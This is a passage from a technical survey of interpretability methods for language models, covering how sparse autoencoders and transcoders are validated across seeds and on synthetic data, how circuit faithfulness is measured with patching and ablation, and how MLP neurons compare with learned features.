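Middling MMCS values are hard to interpret. A single learned direction halfway between two perpendicular true directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it gets an MMCS of 0.71 even though it doesn't separate them. Random directions also score above zero, because the measure uses the highest cosine among many directions. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the expected value is about 0.35.

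Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with the SAE settings matched to the data. The ratio of 32 features per dimension equals the ratio of units to residual stream dimensions in their Gemma SAEs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that an SAE found the right features. This is mathematically expected, because the same data can often be broken down into sparse sums in more than one way.

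The artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike those in real text, but the same four designs gave similar results on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. The MMCS was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on $K$, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others, which still explained at least 77% of the variance. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

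*Sparse Transformer*, also by Korznikov and colleagues, describes a more realistic test. They trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire on each token, so each layer's output is a sum of eight known value vectors. For one layer, they trained an SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder on the whole MLP, both with 8,192 units and a $K$ of 8.

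The transcoder's output directions had an MMCS of 0.709 with the true value vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder directions, and the transcoder's error was about a quarter of the SAE's. This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task. It receives the output it has to reconstruct, and that output is the kind of sparse sum SAEs are designed for. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can reconstruct the output from convenient directions that the model does not use, whereas a transcoder also has to predict from the MLP's input which units should fire.

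The transcoder kept its lead when Korznikov and colleagues changed $K$ to 4 or 16 or used BatchTopK, so that it no longer had the same form as the layer it imitates. This counters the objection that the lead came from the matching form. With Matryoshka training, both scores were lower, at 0.559 and 0.365.

Random directions would score about 0.23, so both methods found real information about the neurons. But the transcoder's average of 0.709 is no higher than the score of a unit that mixes two features evenly, and it doesn't show how many neurons the transcoder recovered well. The test also covers only one layer of a five-layer model whose neurons are unusually sparse. This result is a good reason to try transcoders first on an MLP, but it doesn't prove that they recover features in ordinary models.

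### Training again with another seed

No one knows the true features of an ordinary model, but an analyst can check whether two training runs find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

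The units of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them across SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each unit in one SAE with a different unit in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is strict, since in this model's 768 dimensions the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15.

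Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap fell with more units or a higher $K$ and rose with longer training.

A quicker method, used in MMCS, matches each unit to its most similar counterpart, even if several units share one. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing these overlaps barely changed the proportion of matched features. The runs must start from different weights. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

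Features that appear in only one run are less interpretable on average, but many still have good labels. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature matched with it in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

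### Replies in defence of SAEs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer on whether features reappear across random seeds, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained each feature, using a decoder similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. They call features stable if they reappear in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappear in at most 5%.

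Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones fire less often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The unstable features were also more often about spelling, capitals or punctuation.

Together, the unstable features occupied a lower-dimensional region of activation space that was similar from run to run, so they were not simply noise. If many features lie in a single plane, an SAE can describe the plane well with several different sets of directions, and the starting weights may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 80 ordinary artificial features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim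 that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

Stability also depends on the design:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

An analyst can also combine training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that TopK SAEs on language-model activations can reach a consistency of 0.80 with suitable design choices. This score is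 an average correlation between two dictionaries, not the percentage of features they share.

These replies are convincing for the main features of a small SAE but less so for very wide SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs falls with width. Stability also doesn't prove that a feature is correct. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption in every run, so the same gap in a "starts with S" unit could appear each time.

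Some uses of SAEs do not need a unique dictionary. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is known in advance, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. An auditor might use an SAE to find an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions, and a health researcher might use one to find a concept that predicts an illness. Both can then check the concept on new data without the SAE, so it matters little whether another seed would have produced the same unit. The argument does not extend to claims that a concept is absent, since another run might find a unit for deception even if the first SAE has none.

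### Which control answers which doubt

The known-answer tests evaluate a training method, so an analyst can often rely on published results for that design, but has to run the random baselines and extra seeds for the specific SAE being studied. Korznikov and colleagues advise comparing the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately, without combining the results into one pass or fail.

| Doubt | Control | Reassuring result |
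|---|---|---|
| Would random directions score as well? | Frozen-decoder, soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs | The trained SAE clearly beats all three on the measure in question, over several seeds |
| Does the score come from the text and not from what the model learned? | The same SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model | Higher scores on the trained model, and more units that respond to several related tokens |
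| Does the method find the right features? | Artificial data, or a model with known neurons | An MMCS close to 1 and far above that of random directions |
| Is this feature an accident of one run? | Several SAEs with different seeds | A counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in most runs |
| Is a missing feature really absent? | Pooled features from several seeds | No run finds it, though this is still not proof |

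## Testing whether features cause the output

To find out what a model does with a unit, researchers have to change activations and measure what happens to the output. Random baselines and repeated training runs can show that the unit is more than an accident, but they cannot show how the model uses it, and neither can a label. For example, one neuron in layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has an automatic label about the conjunction "and" in lists. Arora and colleagues had the model add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer. In 99.9% of comparisons, this neuron contributed more to a sum ending in 1 than to a sum ending in another digit.

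### From a behaviour to a circuit

The analyst first picks a behaviour narrow enough to measure. In subject-verb agreement, a model that has read "The parents" should give "are" a higher score than "is". The metric $m$ is the difference between the two scores, known as the logit difference. Each prompt also has a counterpart that changes only the number of the subject, here "The parent". The rest of the procedure has four steps:

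1. Estimate how much each unit affects $m$.
2. Keep the $k$ units with the largest estimates as the candidate circuit $C$. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.
3. Ablate all the other units, usually by setting each to its average activation over a dataset, and measure $m$.
4. Restore those units, ablate the circuit instead, and measure $m$ again.

Let $m(M)$ be the metric for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ its value with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ its value with only the circuit active, and $m(\bar C)$ its value with only the remaining units active. Each is an average over many prompts. Then

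$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives 0.85, the circuit's completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1.

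Faithfulness alone would miss backup units. If two neurons both detect plural subjects and either is enough to produce the full logit difference, a circuit that includes only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But when the analyst ablates that circuit, the other neuron still produces the full difference, so the completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a neuron.

A circuit should also perform better than a random set of connections of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit outperforms all 100.

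### Estimating each unit's effect

Activation patching is the most direct way to rank units. The analyst replaces one unit's activation with its value on the counterpart prompt, runs the model again and records the change in $m$. This takes a separate run for every unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient of $m$. If a unit's activation is $v$ on the prompt and $v'$ on the counterpart, its estimated effect is

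$$(v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. The estimate is exact if $m$ changes linearly between $v'$ and $v$, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose $m = \min(v, 1)$, so the metric rises with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat. If $v = 3$ and $v' = 0$, patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $v = 3$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

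Integrated gradients (IG) measures the gradient at several points between the two activations and averages the results:

$$(v - v')\,\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

With ten steps, the gradient in the example is 1 at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and zero at the other seven points. The average is 0.3, and multiplying it by 3 gives an estimate of 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. More steps would make the estimate more accurate, but each step needs its own backward pass. Running these steps separately for each unit would take more computation than patching the unit, so the analyst has to move many units together, which adds some error.

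Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, avoid the repeated passes by simplifying the model around one prompt. RelP stands for relevance patching, and in a gated model it works as follows:

1. Run the original model and store the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the sigmoid factor inside each Swish function.
2. Treat these stored numbers as constants. The simplified model still gives the original output on this prompt, but its gradients are different.
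3. Halve the gradient wherever the gate and up projections multiply each other.
4. Make one backward pass and multiply each unit's resulting coefficient by $v - v'$.

The halving corrects for double counting. If the gate is $3x$ and the up projection is $2x$, their product is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the output is 6, but the input times the gradient is 12, because the gradient has one term for each factor and each term contributes 6. Halving keeps the total score the same as it passes back through the layer.

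RelP is still an approximation. Its rule for Swish freezes the ratio of output to input, which in the $\min(v,1)$ example is 1/3. The estimates then depend on the counterpart's activation:

| $v'$ (with $v = 3$) | True effect | One gradient | IG, ten steps | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

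RelP does not always outperform other methods. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. The gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over five tasks and many circuit sizes, was 0.08 for both RelP and a method using one ordinary gradient, and 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients.

### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

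Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) used these tools to compare neurons with learned features in Llama 3.1 8B. Their benchmark has four sentence types, from "The parents" to sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they chose units using 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. The learned features came from published SAEs eight times as wide as the activations they rebuild.

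With integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching to RelP closed the gap with SAE circuits, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. It helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream.

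These results change how to read earlier comparisons. In the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. They followed an earlier study by Marks and colleagues, whose benchmark Arora and colleagues reused. Arora and colleagues criticise this kind of work for taking its "neurons" from the MLP output.

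The comparison was fair to SAEs in one respect, since an SAE circuit could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, even though nobody can label that error. This matters because removing the residual-stream errors in Pythia-70M severely damaged the model's performance.

Arora and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the width of the SAE made little difference in the smaller model. Because most real behaviours don't come with neatly paired prompts, they also ranked units without the counterpart prompts, measuring each activation relative to zero. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits.

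The neurons' positions suggest how the circuit works. In "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons at "secretaries" and "near" tend to respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the last layers and relate to the verb's form. One of the middle-layer neurons fires on plural nouns in several languages.

Two hundred neurons are still a lot to interpret, and the connections between them are harder to interpret. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They estimated the direct effect of one neuron on another, excluding paths through other MLP neurons, using RelP, which worked better than integrated gradients.

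### Finding the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues also tested neuron labels by changing activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer in one step, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the state.

They used RelP to find neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons after they excluded 12 that were active on every task. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study had found the same six categories in a different model using cross-layer transcoders.

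They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model output the capital of a different state.

The clearest result came from a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079−. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 across all 50 questions. On most of them, changing the neuron could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital. The evidence for the six groups is weaker, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and set a separate steering strength for each group.

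### What to put in place of an ablated activation

Ablation should remove a unit's information, but any replacement value can also disrupt the rest of the model. Suppose a unit always has an activation of 5. It carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero could disrupt later layers that rely on the constant. Setting it to its mean changes nothing. But for other units, the mean can also disrupt later layers. A unit that is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value those layers never received in training.

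Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model least, which they find by gradient descent. They tested this on attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the damage was 11.1% of that from zero ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. Since no constant can carry information about the input, they attribute the extra damage from zero and mean ablation entirely to spoofing.

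The value that replaces an ablated activation also determines which task the circuit has to perform. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the example of a model that has to choose between two names. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information those sentences share, including that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to work out that a name is needed.

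Faithfulness scores can change greatly with the method used to replace activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selects circuits by replacing activations with those from a counterpart prompt. Under mean ablation on a code-documentation task, its circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation requires larger circuits than mean ablation. When Arora and colleagues repeated their unpaired experiments with zero ablation, MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits.

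The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 0.3. Dividing the averages gives 56%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score even if it behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

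### Units that cancel and layers that compensate

A circuit can get perfect scores even when it leaves out important units. Suppose unit A adds 2 to the logit difference, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3, so the intact model's total is 2. Ablating a unit removes its contribution, so ablating both B and C leaves the total at 2, and a circuit containing only A matches the intact model.

| Active units | Logit difference |
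|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| A only | 2 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A and C | −1 |

A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, yet removing B alone reverses the model's preference. Ranking units one at a time would put B ahead of A, so the risk of leaving out units like B is greatest when an algorithm searches directly for the smallest set with a good score. A ranked circuit could still omit many weaker units whose effects cancel, and Arora and colleagues' main test would not detect this because it ablates everything outside the circuit together.

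A different problem is that normalisation can make a circuit appear to outperform the whole model. Before computing the final token scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate supports the correct answer. Dividing by the length, 5, gives a support of 0.6. If the circuit wrote only 1 of the 3 and the analyst sets everything else to zero, the stream becomes (1, 0), which has a length of 1. The support is then 1, although the circuit contributed only a third of the evidence.

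Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect for an attention head in the last layer. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors before and after the ablation, $z$ the correct token's original score, and $\Delta D$ the change in what the head itself adds to that score. The total change is

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

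If the head added 0.5 to a score of 15, and ablating it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The measured drop is therefore less than half of the head's contribution. Zero ablation of one head in Pythia-160M reduced the divisor on every token examined, which were the 2% of tokens where the head had contributed most. An analyst can avoid this distortion by keeping the divisors at their original values.

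Later layers can also change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which removing one attention layer leads another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families, although it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit was unimportant.

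### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

One proposed remedy for cancellation is to ablate many different subsets of the units outside the circuit. In the example with A, B and C, the logit difference stays at 2 if B and C are both kept or both removed, but changes to −1 or 5 if only one is removed. Testing a few random subsets would therefore probably reveal the problem.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds this test into training, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add an adversary in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that sum to the original weights. A second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The test multiplies each piece by a number between $g$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be partly or wholly removed. The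 model's predictions should stay nearly the same whether these numbers are random or an adversary chooses them to do the most damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a fake decomposition to explain why the model's output should stay the same even when some of the unneeded pieces remain. For every text, someone could invent a separate piece that reproduces the model's output on that text and does nothing else. Removing all the other pieces would give a perfect score, though the pieces would reveal nothing about how the model works. The requirement rules out this decomposition. It also lets analysts combine explanations of different behaviours, because the pieces for one should not disturb another.

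They tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, where about 205 of roughly 10,000 working pieces mattered at each token. Random ablations raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Against the adversary, the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions do not change, was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces could therefore change the output completely.

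Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny amounts of random interference into a large effect. They have no precise rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest testing the ablations an analyst might realistically make, on the texts the analyst cares about. Causal scrubbing is also a hard test to pass. It swaps in activations from other texts wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits fail this test.

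## Neurons against learned features in the same model

About 200 neurons can account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B as well as SAE features do, so circuit size alone is a weak reason to train a second network to learn features. The original reason was that, in 2023 and 2024, learned features seemed far easier to interpret than neurons. Newer comparisons show a much smaller difference, and the latest shows that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons.

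### The early case for learned features

Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-layer model with the 4,096 features of an SAE trained on those neurons. One author scored a mixed set of neurons and features without knowing which was which. To avoid judging units only by the passages that activated them most strongly, they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew passages from all of them. The scorer gave points for confidence in an explanation, for how well it fitted the passages and the tokens the unit promoted, and for how specific it was.

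The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron got 0, which means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval got 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They left out 460 of the SAE's features because these were dead or fired extremely rarely, which probably helped the features' scores a little.

They also tested whether the labels predict a unit's effect on the model's output. Claude was given a unit's label and asked whether the unit strongly promotes a particular token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The SAE had learned only from the activations, without any information about how the model uses them, so this result is harder to explain as a by-product of the SAE's training.

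Some of the features had no counterpart among the neurons. For example, one feature fired on Hebrew text, but its activations correlated at only 0.1 with those of the most similar neuron. A search of the passages that activated each neuron most strongly found no Hebrew.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random features from their 1-million-feature SAE and 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus labelled each feature and neuron, then predicted its activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The features also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on the 0-to-3 specificity rubric. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

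This second comparison changed both the type of unit and its location, since the features came from the residual stream and the neurons from MLP layers. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that five layers each strengthen a little might match no single neuron, however readable those neurons are. The low correlations therefore show that the SAE found something different from the neurons, but not that the neurons of any one layer describe that layer poorly.

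### Near parity on SAEBench

Ye and colleagues put neurons through the SAEBench measures alongside published SAEs and transcoders, all from the same MLP layer. They tested the neurons as they are and with only the ten largest activations kept at each token. They also included the neurons of a randomly initialised model. These are the AutoInterp scores for a middle layer of each model:

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Above random | Llama-3.1-8B | Above random |
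|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.111 | – | – |
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.103 | 0.817 | 0.161 |
| TopK neurons | 0.772 | 0.093 | 0.807 | 0.151 |
| Plain neurons | 0.710 | 0.031 | 0.751 | 0.095 |
| Random model | 0.679 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 |

The methods have similar raw scores but differ more clearly in how far they score above the random model. On Gemma, plain neurons have only 30% of the SAE's advantage over the random model. Thresholding, which drops weak activations, raises this to 90%. On Llama, the figures are 59% and 94%. Thresholding therefore removes most of the difference between neurons and SAE features.

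These percentages are rough, because the uncertainty Ye and colleagues report for each score, about ±0.25, is larger than any gap in the table, including the one between the SAE and the random model. The baseline may also be too low for the thresholded neurons. The random model's neurons reproduce their layer's output perfectly, so they must be unthresholded, and thresholding might have raised their score too. The matching baseline for the SAE would be an SAE trained on the random model, and Heap and colleagues found that such SAEs can score well.

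Thresholding to a few neurons per token makes the units easier to label, but they carry less of the layer's information. In sparse probing on Gemma, accuracy fell from 0.827 with plain neurons to 0.768 with ten neurons per token, below the random model's score. Ten neurons per token also explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

Neurons did better on absorption, scoring 0.000 against 0.087 for the SAE and 0.025 for the transcoder. This is expected, because no sparsity penalty favors keeping a neuron inactive when a more specific one fires. But the random model scored 0.007, so a low absorption score isn't evidence that the units are meaningful. SAEs did clearly better on spurious correlation removal, scoring 0.170 against 0.045 for thresholded neurons. However, Ye and colleagues found that measure highly unstable, and it is one of the two that Chanin advises against using.

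The hand inspection of 50 units per method gave these counts:

| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| TopK neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Plain neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |

The transcoder's lead comes mostly from superficial features, such as those that respond to a single word. With 50 units per method, the differences among the other three are too small to rank them. The most surprising result is that the annotator could not interpret 70% of the SAE's features. Judging units by the passages that activate them most strongly also favours neurons, because their weaker activations are the hardest to interpret.

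Neurons and learned features can have similar scores and still be different units. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of the Gemma transcoder's features with the neurons' value vectors. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% were below 0.3 with all of them. Ye and colleagues suggested that the transcoder might have divided neurons into simpler parts or learned features the layer doesn't have.

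### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Counting every feature once gives equal weight to a feature that fires on one token in a million and one that fires constantly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski also took into account how often the features fire, they got very different results.

They first split each neuron by sign, as described earlier, so that each half has one input direction $t_i$ (a sum or difference of its gate and up rows) and one output direction $v_i$ (its value vector, with the matching sign). A transcoder feature with encoder row $e_j$ and decoder column $d_j$ is a neuron feature if both sides match the same neuron:

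$$\cos(e_j, t_i) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_j, v_i) > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. Such a match can't be a coincidence, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the best of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity below 0.1. In most of the transcoders examined, the matched features also form a cluster separate from the rest. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of a feature's squared length can still lie outside the neuron's direction.

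With a threshold of 0.7, they measured the share of neuron features in 13 published transcoders. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Share of all features, later half | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (low L0) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
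| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

In seven of the 13 models, neuron features made up more than half of the activations in the later half of the model. The share depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.6 and a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, it ranged from 38% to 83%. A small number of neuron features can account for so many activations because they fire more than ten times as often as the others. That also explains how Ye and colleagues could find few matches in a transcoder even though its most active features may have been neurons.

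A neuron feature usually acts like its neuron with a higher threshold for firing. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its matching neuron. The neuron's activation predicted very well when the feature would fire, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. (An AUC of 1 means the neuron was always more active on tokens where the feature fired than on tokens where it did not, and 0.5 means no relation.)

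The features also have similar effects to the neurons. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing those neurons cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a published transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the output. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%, while removing only the 63 that closely matched a neuron cut it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But accuracy fell much further when those 24 were removed along with the 63, which suggests that they do contribute. They may act as backups that matter only once the main features are gone.

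### Whether the other features are real

If about half of the activations come from copies of neurons, the case for transcoders depends on the features behind the other half. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested these features in several ways, mostly at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both:

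| Features per transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

More than 90% of the neuron features in the smallest transcoder reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. Making the transcoder 32 times as wide roughly doubled the number of repeatable features, to a total close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. So few of the other features reappeared partly because many had hardly been trained. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, their encoder rows still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, compared with nearly zero for the neuron features.

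Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that most repeatable features are neurons holds for TopK transcoders of moderate width, but not for the JumpReLU design that Google DeepMind uses in Gemma Scope. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 reappeared with another seed, and at most 13,000 of those, or 19%, could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest.

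They next asked whether the features respond to changes in the input as the MLP does. A transcoder can match the MLP's output on ordinary text while computing it differently. Suppose an MLP copies the first coordinate of its input, and the first two coordinates are always equal in ordinary text. A transcoder that copies the second coordinate reconstructs the output perfectly, but it would be wrong if only one of the two changed. The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly, shows the difference. In this example it is (1, 0) for the MLP and (0, 1) for the transcoder, so their cosine similarity is 0.

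For a transcoder whose active units respond linearly, the Jacobian is a sum over the units active at that token:

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} d_j\, e_j^\top$$

This lets researchers leave out a group of features and see what the rest contribute. The full Gemma Scope transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's Jacobian. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the model's own neurons did better than the full transcoder, typically by 0.1 to 0.2.

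Some of this follows from the definition of neuron features as those whose weights resemble the MLP's. The low value for the other features is more informative, because they account for more than a third of the activations in that layer and could have approximated the MLP's behaviour in combination, even if none matched a single neuron. However, the test covers only small changes, and an ablation is a large change.

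Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLPs with sparse versions and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Thresholded neurons alone did worse than transcoders. With the trained linear map described earlier, they kept the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still higher. Adding more trained terms lowered this error but brought the predictions no closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

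The comparison isn't quite even, because the correction was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence itself, and the transcoders had no such correction. The comparison does show that the top neurons retain enough information for good predictions, but it is unclear how well a transcoder would do after the same extra training.

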